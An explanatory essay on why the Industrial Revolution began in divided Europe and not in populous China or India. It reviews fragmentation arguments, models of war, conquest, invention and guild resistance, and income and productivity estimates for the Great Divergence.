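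Walter Scheidel, a historian of the ancient world, makes the boldest version of the argument in *Escape from Rome*. Rome ruled more than 80 percent of Europe's people, while no later power ruled more than about 20 percent. Scheidel calls the lasting absence of such an empire the most important precondition for the Industrial Revolution. He argues that rival explanations based on institutions, trade or a culture of invention all depend on it. The Glorious Revolution illustrates this dependence, because James II's opponents could turn to a foreign ruler who had his own army.

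However, political division can be only one of several conditions for the Industrial Revolution. Europe had been divided for more than a thousand years before the first factories, and division does not explain why they appeared in Britain.

### Books and people that could leave

Rulers find it harder to suppress an idea if its author or publisher can cross a border. In a column for VoxEU, Mokyr describes how the Catholic Church's ban on Galileo's work failed. Smugglers took his writings out of Italy, and publishers printed them in the Protestant cities of Strasbourg (1635) and Leiden (1638). Spinoza's Amsterdam publisher misled the censors by giving Hamburg as the place of publication on the title page.

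Merchants and craftsmen could leave too. After Louis XIV outlawed Protestantism in France in 1685, many French Protestants took their skills to England, the Netherlands and Prussia. The risk of losing such people gave rulers a reason to treat them better, although it did not deter Louis.

### Many experiments at once

Even if nobody moves, political division lets governments make different decisions about the same proposal. Christopher Columbus failed to persuade the king of Portugal to fund his voyage, but the rulers of Spain later agreed.

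If each ruler has an 80 percent chance of rejecting a useful invention, the invention has a 20 percent chance of surviving in an empire under a single ruler. If ten rulers decide independently, the chance that all of them reject it is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent, so it has about an 89 percent chance of surviving in at least one state.

Each of the ten rulers is as likely to accept the invention as the emperor would be, and on average only two do. At first, then, the expected share of people who benefit is the same as under an empire. The advantage of division comes later, when the other eight rulers see that the invention works and copy it. Peter the Great, for example, adopted foreign technology in Russia to keep up with his rivals. Competition between cities could also weaken resistance from guilds.

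### War as a tournament

Gunpowder originated in China, but by the 1700s Europeans had the best gunpowder weapons. In *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*, Hoffman (2012) argues that competition alone cannot explain why Europeans developed these weapons further than anyone else. He models war as a tournament in which rulers improve their weapons by using them.

In a simple tournament of this kind, two rulers can fight over a prize worth P, such as a province. Each pays a fixed cost b to enter, for example to build a navy. They then choose their levels of military effort, z₁ and z₂, which cost them c₁ and c₂ per unit. If the first ruler's chance of winning equals his share of the total effort, his expected gain is:

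P · z₁/(z₁ + z₂) − c₁ · z₁ − b

When each ruler makes the best choice against the other, their total effort is:

z₁ + z₂ = P/(c₁ + c₂)

If the prize is worth 100 and effort costs both rulers 1 per unit, each exerts 25 units of effort and can expect to gain 25 before paying the fixed cost. If effort costs the second ruler 3 per unit, his expected gain before the fixed cost falls to 6.25. With a fixed cost of 10, he would stay out, and there would be no war.

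The more effort rulers put into war, the more chances they have to discover a better gun or tactic, so weapons improve fastest where evenly matched rulers often fight over valuable prizes. European kings were in this position, but a Chinese emperor usually had no neighbor of similar strength. Heavy cannon were also less useful against horsemen from the grasslands north of China than against city walls.

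This explains European guns better than British spinning machines. Some military technology did have civilian uses. John Wilkinson's method of boring cannon, patented in 1774, led to the accurate cylinders he made for James Watt's steam engines. War may also have encouraged mechanization indirectly. An article at History News Network describes European manufacturers' heavy use of machinery as an unintended result of persistent political strife. If fighting makes the countryside dangerous, for example, workshops may move behind city walls, where food and therefore labor cost more. Their owners would then have the same reason to save labor as in Allen's account. But the article also says that machine-based methods had no clear cost advantage until after 1750, so any benefit from strife would have taken centuries to appear.

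### Why nobody rebuilt the Roman Empire

Rome had advantages that no later European state could match. In *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions*, a review of Scheidel's book, Koyama (2021) estimates that Rome had over 5 percent of its population under arms in 225 BC, while most settled farming societies managed less than 1 percent. Rome was also the only power that ever held the whole Mediterranean coast for long.

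Scheidel examines seven later occasions when someone might have built a comparable empire, from the eastern Roman attempt to reconquer the west in the sixth century to Napoleon's wars. He concludes that no small change in events would have produced one on any of these occasions.

One reason Europe stayed divided was taxation. New Chinese dynasties could revive the land tax, but in western Europe the Roman tax system gradually disappeared. Kings with little revenue had to bargain with their nobles, and the Catholic Church played rulers off against one another. By the time the Habsburgs, Louis XIV and Napoleon had large armies, the other states were strong enough to combine against them.

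Ko, Koyama and Sng argue in *Unified China and Divided Europe* that the severe threat of invasion from one direction, the steppe, encouraged the Chinese to unite under one government. Europeans faced threats from several directions, which a single distant capital would have struggled to meet.

### A simulation of conquest

In his popular fractured-land hypothesis, Jared Diamond argued that mountains, forests and an indented coastline kept Europe divided, while great rivers united China. Hoffman objected that China is more mountainous. More than 33 percent of its traditional farming region lies above 1,000 meters, compared with about 6 percent of Europe.

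Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues (2023), in *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis*, tested the idea with a simulation. They divided the world's land into 65,641 hexagonal cells, each with a radius of 28 kilometers, about a day's walk. For each cell they recorded how rugged, hot or cold it is and how many calories the best local cereal could yield. China has 1,415 cells and western Europe 1,285.

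The simulation begins in 1000 BC, with every cell an independent state, and runs to AD 1500 in steps of five years. In each step, conflicts break out at random along the borders between cells, most often between fertile ones. If the two cells belong to different states, the states go to war, and state i defeats state j with probability:

Yᵢ / [(Yᵢ + Yⱼ)(1 + D)]

Y is the total productivity of a state's land, and D measures how hard the terrain and climate make conquest. On easy ground, where D is 0, a state with 60 units of productivity has a 60 percent chance of defeating one with 40. In very rugged terrain, where D is 2, its chance falls to 20 percent, the weaker state's chance falls to 13 percent, and two thirds of wars change nothing.

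The winner takes only the contested cell, but this adds to its resources for the next war. Border cells can also break away, especially if they are hard to control or the state has a long frontier. Wars across the sea are rarer, and a state can use only a third of the resources it holds overseas.

To measure unity, the researchers squared each state's share of a region's cells and added up the results. A region held by one state scores 1, and a region split equally among five states scores 0.2. Over 30 runs, China's average score passed 0.5 around AD 500 and approached 1 by 1500, while Europe's was still about 0.2. The researchers then removed obstacles and differences in farmland to see which mattered.

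| Version of the simulation | Result |
|---|---|
| Real obstacles and farmland | China unites; Europe stays divided |
| No heat or cold, but real mountains, seas and farmland | China unites faster than Europe; Europe is less divided than before |
| No obstacles of any kind, real farmland | China unites first; an empire from eastern Europe conquers the west a few centuries later |
| Real obstacles, equally fertile land everywhere | Almost the same as with real farmland |
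| No obstacles, equally fertile land everywhere | China and Europe unite at a similar pace |

So either mountains and seas or the pattern of farmland would be enough to make China unite sooner than Europe. This also answers Hoffman's objection, because the position of the mountains matters more than their total area. The Alps and Pyrenees cut Italy and Spain off from France. China's highest ground lies in the south and west, which leaves a large, fertile plain in the north. Whoever controlled that plain could usually overpower everyone else.

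In another test, the researchers started the simulation from the map of AD 250, when Rome was still dominant and China had split into three kingdoms. The simulated Roman Empire never returned if it collapsed, while China reunited after every collapse.

The simulation was less successful elsewhere. It produced large states across sub-Saharan Africa and empires in Argentina and the eastern United States until the researchers accounted for tropical disease, the slow spread of maize and other local conditions. Its states also cannot form alliances, though alliances against the strongest power would probably have kept Europe even more divided. The results make geography a convincing explanation for Europe's division, but the simulation does not test whether division made Europe richer.

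### Division against scale

Under the scale explanation, an empire should have an advantage, because all its people can share the same ideas. In *Population, technology and fragmentation*, Lagerlof (2014) asks why the Industrial Revolution began in divided Europe when empires used to lead the world in technology. He uses a model to weigh this scale effect against competition, which leads rulers to waste resources on armies but also gives them a reason to invest in new technology.

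A small extension of Kremer's equation shows what is at stake. Suppose an empire of 100 million people splits into ten equal states, and competition makes each person 50 percent more inventive. If no ideas cross borders, each state has 10 million people producing ideas at 1.5 times the old rate, which is like having 15 million people in the empire. If a share s of foreign ideas arrives, the figure in millions becomes:

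1.5 × (10 + 90s)

This exceeds 100 only if s is above about 0.63, so even with a large gain from competition, division speeds up progress only if nearly two thirds of foreign ideas get through.

Inventors also need customers. In 1769, the manufacturer Matthew Boulton told James Watt that Watt's engine was not worth making for only three counties, but was well worth making "for all the world". Mokyr applies the same reasoning to books. Small, closed markets would have discouraged people from writing them, but European scholars shared Latin and a classical education, and printing and better postal services spread their work. He argues that Europe benefited from political division because its scholars still shared a single market for ideas.

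Too much contact can also be a disadvantage if everyone copies the same solution and stops trying others. In the computer model in *Divide and conquer*, a population of a given size accumulates the most knowledge when it is partly divided. Completely isolated groups lose skills and miss one another's discoveries, while fully connected groups have less variety to build on. We cannot tell from the model whether eighteenth-century Europe was near the best level of division.

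### Divided regions that did not industrialize

China had no single government for nearly a thousand of the roughly 2,130 years between its first unification in 221 BC and the revolution of 1911. The Southern Song period, from 1127 to 1279, was one of several long periods of division, none of which led to an industrial revolution.

Fernández-Villaverde and Koyama's group offer a partial answer. Europe's weaker states could join forces against the strongest one, but China's smaller states had little hope once a rival controlled the northern plain, so Chinese rulers had less reason to expect competition to last. In Southeast Asia, states were often too small and fragile to play the part of Europe's medium-sized states.

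The Mughal Empire, which had ruled most of India, broke up into competing states in the first half of the eighteenth century. These states did not industrialize either, but they had little time, because the British East India Company began its conquests in Bengal in 1757. India had also been divided for much of its earlier history, as had the Middle East, so Mokyr accepts that division was not enough.

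He answers that Europe combined political division with a shared intellectual life. But scholars across the Middle East shared Arabic, and educated people in much of India shared Persian, so a common language was not unique to Europe. Printing and the post may have distinguished Europe from these regions, and they would also help explain why Europe's division did not benefit it sooner. However, each added condition makes the theory fit Europe better and leaves fewer other regions on which to test it.

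### The cost of war

Koyama's figures give a rough idea of the burden of European rivalry. England and France each had about 2 percent of their people under arms in 1695, compared with about 0.5 percent in China in 1700. Many of these soldiers would otherwise have been farming or making things, and everyone else paid taxes to support them. Governments also protected their own producers from foreign competition, which reduced trade. Mokyr thinks the benefits of division outweighed these losses in the very long run, but this is a historical judgment rather than a measurement.

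Ko, Koyama and Sng argue that China's unified government could keep taxes lower, so the population grew faster in peacetime, but that an invasion could do more damage because so much depended on one state. In Kremer's model, the resulting fall in population would also mean fewer inventors. Political division only partly protected Europeans from disasters on this scale, such as the Thirty Years' War.

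## Growth models in which institutions decide what extra people add

Each rival explanation so far is about something that changes how much a given number of people can invent or put to use. Some economists have therefore built models that combine population size with institutions. These models differ on whether more people can make up for bad institutions.

### Jones's accounting of new ideas

In *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (2001), Charles Jones starts from Kremer's loop between people and ideas and adds a reward for finding ideas. The number of new ideas in a year is:

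new ideas = δ · (πL)^λ · A^φ

L is labor, A is the stock of existing ideas and δ is a constant. The innovation share, π, is the fraction of output that people receive for producing new ideas. Jones uses it to represent property rights and other institutions that reward inventors. If inventors earn about as much as everyone else, π is also roughly the share of all work that goes into invention, so πL is the equivalent number of full-time inventors. The exponent λ replaces Kremer's ψ and is below 1 if inventors duplicate one another's work, and φ means the same as before.

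In a population of 10 million, an innovation share π of 0.1 percent gives the equivalent of 10,000 inventors. Doubling either the population or π would raise that to 20,000 and, if λ is 3/4, increase the flow of ideas by 68 percent.

Jones set λ at 3/4 and φ at 1/2, and estimated that the flow of ideas was about 110,000 times as large in the twentieth century as between 25,000 and 10,000 BC.

| Source of the increase | Factor | Number of doublings |
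|---|---|---|
| Larger population | 108 | 6.8 |
| Larger stock of earlier ideas | 4 | 2.0 |
| Higher innovation share | 245 | 7.9 |
| All three multiplied | about 110,000 | 16.7 |

The factors already allow for duplicated effort. Population had to grow about 500-fold to contribute a factor of 108, and π had to rise about 1,500-fold to contribute a factor of 245. Better rewards for inventors account for slightly under half of the doublings, more than population does. But part of population's contribution is a delayed effect of π, because a higher innovation share in one century means more ideas, more food and therefore more people in the next.

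### How much the result depends on λ

If inventors rarely duplicate one another's work, population growth explains more of the increase and π explains less. The table below uses Jones's total and his factor of 4 for earlier ideas, with the rest recalculated for other values of λ.

| λ | Factor from population | Factor from π | Rise in π itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 23 | 1,170 | 1.4 million-fold |
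| 3/4 (Jones's choice) | 108 | 245 | 1,500-fold |
| 1 | 510 | 51 | 51-fold |
| 6/5 (Kremer's illustration) | 1,800 | 15 | 9-fold |

Population contributes more than π once λ exceeds about 0.8, very close to the value Jones chose. Nobody has measured λ over thousands of years, so it is uncertain which cause contributed more.

The top row can probably be ruled out. Even if inventors had received all of twentieth-century output, a 1.4 million-fold rise would mean the few million people alive in 25,000 BC had the equivalent of only two or three full-time inventors. With λ at 3/4 and a modern innovation share of, say, 5 percent, they would have had about a hundred.

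### What the innovation share measures

There are no records of what inventors earned in 5000 BC, so Jones inferred π from the history of population. He used his model to calculate from population growth how many new ideas people must have had, then chose the value of π at which the available number of people would produce that many. He assumed its twentieth-century value.

This makes π a residual, the part of the increase that population and earlier ideas cannot explain. Rewards for inventors could have raised the number of ideas per person, but so could printing, schooling or a better understanding of nature, and each would appear in the calculation as a higher innovation share. Mokyr could accept all of Jones's arithmetic and still credit the Enlightenment. Errors in the population estimates also end up in π.

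The timing also weakens π as an explanation of the Industrial Revolution, because π rises most afterwards. A late rise is believable, since companies and governments began to employ large numbers of full-time researchers in the twentieth century, but it cannot have produced the spinning jenny or Watt's steam engine.

When Jones ran the model without this late improvement, the transition to modern growth still happened because a growing population kept adding ideas, but it came about 300 years later. That delay is short relative to the 27,000 years simulated, though it would have lasted many lifetimes. In this model, the feedback between population and ideas makes modern growth likely to begin eventually, and institutions strongly affect when.

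### Artisans who block machines

In Jones's model, institutions affect how many ideas people produce, but nobody can block the use of an idea once it exists, as the workers who wrecked Hargreaves's machines tried to do. Desmet, Greif and Parente (2018) center their theory on such resistance in *Spatial Competition, Innovation and Institutions*. They argue that it ended when cities began to compete closely for one another's customers, and that a larger market alone could not have ended it.

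Their model has two identical cities with many industries, each surrounded by farmland. Artisans make all the goods at first and earn more than farm laborers. Then a machine becomes available that raises output per production worker and needs no special skill, so a factory can hire laborers from the countryside. But the machine has a higher fixed cost, which a firm must pay however little it sells.

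The artisans stand to lose their higher wages. In each trade and city they can form a guild, an association of people in the same craft, and ban the machine. The guild lifts the ban only if the industry's profits are large enough to cover each member's full loss.

Two conditions must therefore hold before machines spread. The firm's threshold is the point at which a single firm could make a profit with the machine. The artisans' threshold is the point at which the industry could also afford to compensate the artisans:

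V · Π / G + w_u ≥ w_s

V is the number of firms in the industry and city, Π is the profit each would make with the machine, and G is the number of artisans. An artisan who loses his trade earns the laborer's wage w_u instead of the skilled wage w_s.

While the industry is below the firm's threshold, firms don't want the machine, so nobody needs to ban it. Between that threshold and the artisans' higher one, firms want the machine and guilds form to stop them. Once the industry reaches the artisans' threshold, the guilds dissolve and the economy takes off.

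### Why a larger city is not enough

A city can reach the firm's threshold simply by growing. As more workshops open, customers find more varieties of each good and closer substitutes for each variety. Profit margins fall, so each firm has to sell more to break even. A larger firm can spread the fixed cost of a machine over more goods.

The artisans' threshold is different. Suppose a city with no outside trade spends £1,000 a year on cloth, whatever cloth costs. Its 100 artisans earn £10 each, while laborers earn £6. Competition leaves the firms £1 of every £10 of sales to cover fixed costs and profit. A machine lets one worker do the work of two and a half.

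| | With artisans | With machines |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on cloth | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| Production workers | 90 at £10 = £900 | 150 at £6 = £900 |
| Workers needed for the fixed cost | 10 at £10 = £100 | 15 at £6 = £90 |
| Profit | £0 | £10 |

The machines earn the firms a small profit, so the firms want them. But compensating 100 artisans for losing £4 each would take £400. Customers get nearly all the benefit, because competition lowers the price so much that they get about four times as much cloth for the same money.

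If the city doubles in size, it spends £2,000 on cloth and has 200 artisans, who need £800 in compensation. The industry has at most £200 left after paying its production workers. Further growth never closes the gap, because the city's spending on cloth and its number of artisans grow at the same rate.

Trade changes this, because the industry has to compensate only the artisans in its own city but can sell cloth in both. The other city's artisans still charge the old price, so the factories can undercut them and keep a wider margin. If the factories sell £1,500 of cloth across the two cities and keep a third as profit, they have £500, more than the £400 they need.

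Two assumptions make the isolated city's position hopeless. The first is that people spend the same amount on cloth when it becomes cheaper. Desmet and colleagues acknowledge that local growth could have some effect if spending on an industry's goods rose as they became cheaper, though they expect trade to matter more. Cotton doesn't fit this assumption well, because sales of cotton goods grew enormously as prices fell. The second is that only the industry's profits can fund compensation for artisans. A city that taxed the buyers of cheap cloth could pay its artisans without trade. England's parishes did something similar when they used local taxes to support the poor, including people who had lost their work to machines.

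### Evidence from English cities

Mokyr's argument about rival states also applies to towns, where competition could break a ban on a machine. The gig mill was a machine for finishing woollen cloth. In Wiltshire and Somerset, the shearers who did this work by hand kept it from spreading for nearly two decades through lawsuits, strikes and violence. The shearers of Gloucester were less willing to use force, and in 1794 mill owners there began to finish coarse cloth by machine. Gloucester took business from Wiltshire and Somerset, whose shearers eventually gave up. In 1604, the Dutch city of Leiden refused to ban a new ribbon loom because it feared that the industry would move to Delft.

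To measure such competition, Desmet and colleagues calculated the average distance a city's producers had to travel to reach as many people in other cities as lived in their own. They counted only cities of at least 5,000 people.

| | Average city population | People in other cities within 20 km | Average distance to match own population |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, 1700 | 25,100 | 1,300 | 44 km |
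| England, 1776 | 30,500 | 26,600 | 37 km |
| England, 1800 | 21,200 | 73,800 | 21 km |
| China, 1700 | 24,100 | 5,200 | 71 km |
| China, 1776 | 31,000 | 7,000 | 54 km |
| China, 1893 | 31,100 | 6,800 | 53 km |

Chinese and English cities were similar in size, but by 1776 English cities were much closer together. The Chinese figures for 1700 and 1776 are rough because the researchers had city sizes only for 1893 and estimated the earlier sizes from regional and national population growth. The comparison is also between one small country and the average for an empire. A densely settled part of China might have looked more like England, and in this theory a single such region could have been enough to start industrialization.

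They also compared patents in 38 English counties around 1700, 1750 and 1800. Counties had more patents when more people lived in other cities near their own, even after controlling for the county's total urban population and for lasting differences between counties. Once they included this measure, the size of a city's whole market, including its own population, had no detectable effect or a slightly negative one.

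This pattern matches the theory, but patents record where people invented machines, while the model is about where people used them. Many inventions also had no patent. And a successful industry attracts people to nearby towns, so invention may have caused some of the crowding.

### The model's dates for England and China

Desmet and colleagues then chose numbers for the model so that English guilds started blocking machines in 1600. They calculated that the guilds should have stopped when the average city reached about 31,600 people, or 2.8 times its size in 1400, and estimated that England passed that point around 1822.

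They consider this close to the truth, since guild resistance collapsed around the turn of the nineteenth century and Parliament formally abolished guild privileges in 1835. But it is late as a date for the Industrial Revolution, because cotton factories had been spreading for decades. It is also not purely a forecast from earlier data, because they based the machine's cost on a textile mill's profits between 1792 and 1812, and its productivity on changes in the wool industry between 1781 and 1796.

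If English cities had stayed as poorly connected as they were in 1400, they would have needed an average of about 65,100 people for resistance to end. City growth could therefore eventually have been enough without better connections. Larger cities also buy more from one another, so size matters unless trade is impossible.

For China, the greater distance between cities raises the required average to about 38,100 people. The actual average in 1893 was 31,100, so the model correctly implies that Chinese guilds could still block machines, as they did several times. When investors planned a steam-powered cotton mill in Shanghai in 1875–76, the cotton cloth guild resolved that nobody should buy machine-made cloth, local officials feared riots, and the Chinese backers withdrew. Coppersmiths in the southern city of Foshan struck against thin brass sheets from Birmingham, which would have saved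 them the work of hammering, until the merchants sent the metal back to Hong Kong.

The model does less well at predicting when resistance began. It predicts that Chinese guilds would start blocking machines by the late seventeenth century. A few craft guilds appeared then, but most were founded after 1850. Desmet and colleagues argue that guilds had nothing to block until Western machines arrived, after Britain forced China to open its ports in 1842.

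They admit that their theory does not explain why China had no such machines of its own by then, because it describes the choice to adopt a machine that already exists. They add that if China had invented the machines earlier, guilds would have formed earlier to stop them, but this is an implication of the model rather than something that happened. It also does not explain why the hemp-spinning machine of the thirteenth century, which came long before craft guilds of this kind, never came into general use.

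The theory has a similar gap in England. It fits wool finishing, where skilled men had strong organizations, better than cotton spinning, where the early machines replaced women who worked at home and had no guild. Workers without a guild could still resist, as the Luddites did by breaking machines in 1811 and 1812, but they were harder to organize. English governments also often sent troops or refused workers' petitions. If they would have done so regardless of the industry's profits, then government action overcame the resistance, and competition between cities was not essential. The abstract of the published version, *Spatial competition, innovation and institutions* (2020), refers more cautiously to a "possible contribution" to the Industrial Revolution.

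### How clans and guilds spread craft knowledge

Guilds look more useful in *Clans, Guilds, and Markets* (de la Croix, Doepke and Mokyr 2018), which examines how craftsmen learned their skills. Before the Industrial Revolution, few of these skills were written down. A boy learned them by working beside a master, who gained from his labor but might not bother to teach him. Parents would send a son to a stranger only if somebody could punish a master who cheated.

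The model compares four arrangements. In the family, no outsider can enforce an agreement, so boys learn only from their fathers. In a clan, relatives can punish a dishonest master, so boys can also learn from uncles and cousins. A guild enforces apprenticeships throughout a trade, but it restricts their number to keep prices high. In the market, courts enforce apprenticeship contracts, and guilds cannot restrict entry.

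An apprentice copies the best method he has seen and then tries to improve on it. If k is the level of knowledge in one generation and k′ the level in the next, and an apprentice learns from m masters chosen at random, then:

k′ = (m + ν) · k

The term ν measures how good the apprentice's own new ideas are compared with what others already know. Population does not appear in the equation. A country with ten times as many masters also has ten times as many apprentices. If each apprentice still learns from the same number of masters, knowledge grows at the same rate. In Kremer's model, knowledge in the larger country would grow ten times as fast.

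This equation does not apply to a clan, because two uncles probably learned from the same grandfather, and the second uncle can add only what he has worked out himself. If nobody in the clan has new ideas, learning from more relatives adds nothing. Two unrelated masters probably know different methods, and the apprentice can keep the better method.

De la Croix and colleagues calculated how much this matters, with the following results for each 25-year generation.

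| Arrangement | Masters per apprentice | Growth in productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Family | 1.00 | 0.29% |
| Clan | 1.06 | 0.30% |
| Guild | 1.06 | 2.14% |
| Market | 1.08 | 2.87% |

They deliberately gave clans and guilds the same number of masters. The sevenfold difference in growth therefore comes entirely from who the masters are.

European apprentices often trained outside the family. In seventeenth-century London, only 7 to 28 percent trained with a relative. After training, many craftsmen worked for a time as journeymen in other towns, where they picked up local methods. In China, India and the Middle East, craft skills more often stayed within kinship groups. China had guilds, but many were based on common ancestry or place of origin.

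Productivity in western Europe grew faster than in China between 1000 and 1500, by about 2.5 percentage points per generation according to one set of income estimates and 4.8 according to another. The model can reproduce the smaller gap with 1.15 masters per apprentice in Europe and the larger with 1.29. But the researchers chose the cost of teaching to make the model fit these gaps, and no records show how many masters a typical medieval apprentice learned from. The exercise therefore makes the explanation plausible but doesn't show that it is correct.

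Guilds spread knowledge in one model and block machines in the other. Both models can be right, because they compare guilds with different alternatives. Where courts were weak, a guild may have been the best way for a boy to learn from someone outside his family. Once courts could enforce apprenticeships, the guild's restrictions were mostly a burden. Guilds were also less hostile to inventions that made skills more valuable than to those that replaced skilled workers. After 1600, progress was fastest in Britain and the Netherlands, where guilds were relatively weak.

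Population enters the second model indirectly, through the assumption that guilds are cheaper to set up where people live close together. Even at a density where a family economy would adopt guilds, a clan economy may not, because its existing arrangement works better than the family economy's, so it has less to gain.

### Multipliers and thresholds

In Jones's equation, institutions multiply the effect of population on invention. Population and the innovation share appear only as a product, so a society that halves its innovation share can make up the loss by doubling its population. Bad institutions slow invention, but as long as π is above zero, more people still mean more ideas.

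In an isolated city, population growth makes more firms want the machine, but no amount of growth can remove a guild's ban on using it. If several cities trade, growth helps mainly by giving each city more customers in the others. Likewise, artificial minds could make up for weak rewards to inventors but not for a ban on using inventions.

If institutions act as a multiplier, a populous country with poor institutions should keep advancing, though more slowly than a well-governed country of the same size. If they act as a threshold, such a country could use the same methods for centuries and then change quickly once the barrier was removed, even if its population stayed the same. Jones's accounting cannot distinguish these cases, because removing a barrier would appear as a sudden rise in π.

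A barrier to using an invention can also discourage new ones, since an inventor who cannot sell a machine has less reason to build the next. But ideas are nonrival, so a design banned in one city can still be used in another. The shearers of Wiltshire could keep the gig mill out of their county only until Gloucester began to use it. Such a barrier stops progress worldwide only if it holds everywhere at once.

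## Why populous China and India did not industrialize first

If a country's population determined how many ideas it produced, the first factories should have appeared in China or India. The table gives populations in millions.

| | Around 1000 | 1500 | 1750 |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | under 2 | about 2 | about 6 |
| Europe, including Russia | about 40 | about 80 | about 150 |
| China | 39 | 117 | 260 |
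| India | about 75 | about 110 | 190 |

The Chinese figures follow the series in Broadberry, Guan and Li's *China, Europe and the Great Divergence* (2021), and the last Indian figure comes from Macmillan's *Cotton Textile Production and Consumption in India*. The other figures are round numbers from standard population histories, and those for the year 1000 are very rough.

In 1750 China and India together had about 75 times as many people as England.

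The first column also fits the scale explanation poorly. China led the world in technology around 1000, when it had about as many people as Europe and only half as many as India. Some estimates put China's population closer to 60 million, but even that is smaller than India's. China lost its lead over centuries when its population grew faster than Europe's.

### When Asian incomes fell behind

In a 2000 book, the historian Kenneth Pomeranz called the widening gap between north-western Europe and Asia the Great Divergence. He argued that in 1800 the richest parts of China were still as prosperous as those of Europe. Economists have since used tax, farm and trade records to estimate incomes. The table gives income per person in 1990 dollars, on a scale where $400 a year buys bare subsistence.

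| Year | Britain | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1090 | 750 | 820 | no estimate |
| 1500 | 1,110 | 790 | no estimate |
| 1600 | 1,120 | 790 | 680 |
| 1700 | 1,560 | 1,030 | 620 |
| 1750 | 1,710 | 730 | 570 |
| 1800 | 2,080 | 650 | 570 |

Broadberry, Custodis and Gupta estimate in *India and the great divergence* that Indian income was just over 60 percent of the British level in 1600, when their series begins, and less than 15 percent by 1871.

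China's average income was below Britain's by 1400, but an average for a whole empire is hard to compare with one for a small country. Broadberry and Zhai (2025), in *Innovation and the Great Divergence*, therefore compare leading regions. In the eleventh century, average income around Kaifeng, the Northern Song capital, was more than twice Britain's. Later the richest region was the Yangzi Delta, around modern Shanghai, which had about 20 million people in 1600, roughly as many as France. Its average income stayed above Britain's until the very end of the seventeenth century, then declined while Britain's rose. By the 1820s, the Delta's average income was about half the Dutch level.

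Broadberry (2020) reports in *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence* that Pomeranz has since accepted an eighteenth-century date for the divergence. The sociologist Jack Goldstone still argues for a date after 1800. Broadberry (2021) responds in *Historical national accounting and dating the Great Divergence* that Goldstone does not distinguish growth that later reversed, as in China, from growth that lasted, as in Britain.

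The economist Peter Solar objects from the other direction. The first version of the Chinese series greatly overstated government spending, and in *China’s GDP* Solar cut some of its income figures by up to a third. He also doubts that the peak around 1700 is real, and without it the divergence may date from the sixteenth century. Broadberry and colleagues corrected the error, which lowered their figures for the Ming dynasty (1368–1644) by about 14 percent on average, but kept the peak and their date for the divergence. In *China, Europe, and the Great Divergence*, Solar replied that they had dismissed most of his concerns, particularly about their population figures.

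On any of these dates except Goldstone's, Asia was falling behind before there were many factories in Britain.

### Chinese productivity as the population grew

Broadberry and Zhai's estimates of total factor productivity allow a rough check of Kremer's model within China. The populations below come from Broadberry and colleagues' series.

| Period | Population at start and end (millions) | Productivity growth (% a year) |
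|---|---|---|
| 980–1120 | 37 to 125 | 0.13 |
| 1120–1400 | 125 to 72 | −0.03 |
| 1400–1620 | 72 to 145 | −0.18 |
| 1620–1690 | 145 to 144, after a large fall | 0.19 |
| 1690–1840 | 144 to 412 | −0.10 |

The first period fits the scale explanation well. Under the Northern Song, Chinese ironworkers smelted with coke, shipbuilders made larger and more seaworthy ships than any in Europe, and farmers drained land for rice and adopted a quick-ripening variety from Champa, in what is now Vietnam. The population more than tripled. Joseph Needham, the British chemist and historian who documented these achievements, asked why they did not lead to a scientific and industrial revolution, a question historians call the Needham puzzle.

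The later periods fit scale-based growth theories badly. Productivity fell during two long population booms and did best after civil war had killed about a quarter of the population. By 1840 China had more than three times as many people as at the Song peak, but measured productivity was still declining.

Chinese productivity could have declined without any loss of knowledge, and even while new ideas were appearing, because it is measured as a residual that also picks up eroded soil, silted canals and poorly connected markets. To estimate it, Broadberry and Zhai assumed that capital grew as fast as output, since they had little direct evidence on Chinese capital, and they used the number of book titles to measure education. But nobody has found a large flow of new techniques that these figures missed.

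### Pomeranz: coal and colonies

In Pomeranz's account, Britain and the Yangzi Delta faced the same shortage of land, and Britain escaped it through luck. Its coal lay near its towns and ports, while China's largest deposits were in the north-west, far from the delta. Britain could also use land in the Americas, where enslaved people grew its cotton and sugar. Pomeranz calculated that Britain would have needed about 23 million acres of pasture, more than two thirds of England's area, to replace its 1830 cotton imports with wool.

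The growth accounts show that Britain did need a way around its shortage of land. Between the 1690s and the 1830s, British farmland per person shrank by 0.52 percent a year, faster than the 0.33 percent in the delta over nearly the same period. British income per person nevertheless rose by 0.34 percent a year, while the delta's fell by 0.23 percent. The accounts count only farmland in Britain, so they record the benefit of American land and cheap coal as higher productivity. Pomeranz can therefore attribute part of what Broadberry and Zhai call innovation to these resources.

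Pomeranz cannot easily explain the beginning of British growth with coal and colonies. British productivity grew by 0.49 percent a year between the 1640s and the 1690s, but American cotton did not arrive in bulk until the 1790s. Coal was already heating London in the seventeenth century, so it may have helped from the start, as Allen argues. Neither coal nor colonies can explain why the Yangzi delta became poorer after 1700 rather than merely stagnating. Pomeranz's two advantages are most convincing as reasons why British growth continued in the nineteenth century and was not halted by a shortage of land.

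### Elvin's high-level equilibrium trap

The historian Mark Elvin proposed in 1973 that China's success with traditional methods had trapped it. Farmers already got so much from each acre that it was difficult to increase yields without modern inputs such as chemical fertilizer. The large harvests supported a dense population that ate nearly all of them, so families had little left to invest or to spend on manufactures. Labor was cheap and materials were expensive. Good waterways and markets also let merchants relieve local shortages through trade, whereas a less efficient economy might have needed machines.

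In this theory, as in Allen's, more people reduce the reward for inventing. The Yangzi Delta after 1600 closely fits the theory. Merchants and Mechanics' *The Great Divergence* summarizes work by the historians Robert Brenner and Christopher Isett, who estimate that the average farm there shrank from 1.9 acres in 1620 to 1 acre in 1850. Families weeded more thoroughly, spread more fertilizer and sowed winter wheat before the rice. They gave up their oxen, because animals ate grain that people needed. Each extra day of work added less than the one before, and grain output per person fell by about 30 percent between 1600 and 1800.

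Many families also turned to spinning and weaving cotton, even though a day in the rice fields could be worth two and a half times as much. Pomeranz saw this as a healthy spread of specialization and trade, while Brenner and Isett conclude that people took up textiles because their farms could no longer support them. Women and the elderly did most of this work at home for very little pay, so nobody had much reason to build workshops or machines.

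Brenner and Isett blame property arrangements more than technology. Tenants in the Yangzi delta paid fixed rents and divided their land among their sons, who could then marry young. English landlords let large farms to the highest bidder, so younger sons had to earn their own living and married later. On this account, institutions helped determine how fast the population grew, so population was not an independent cause.

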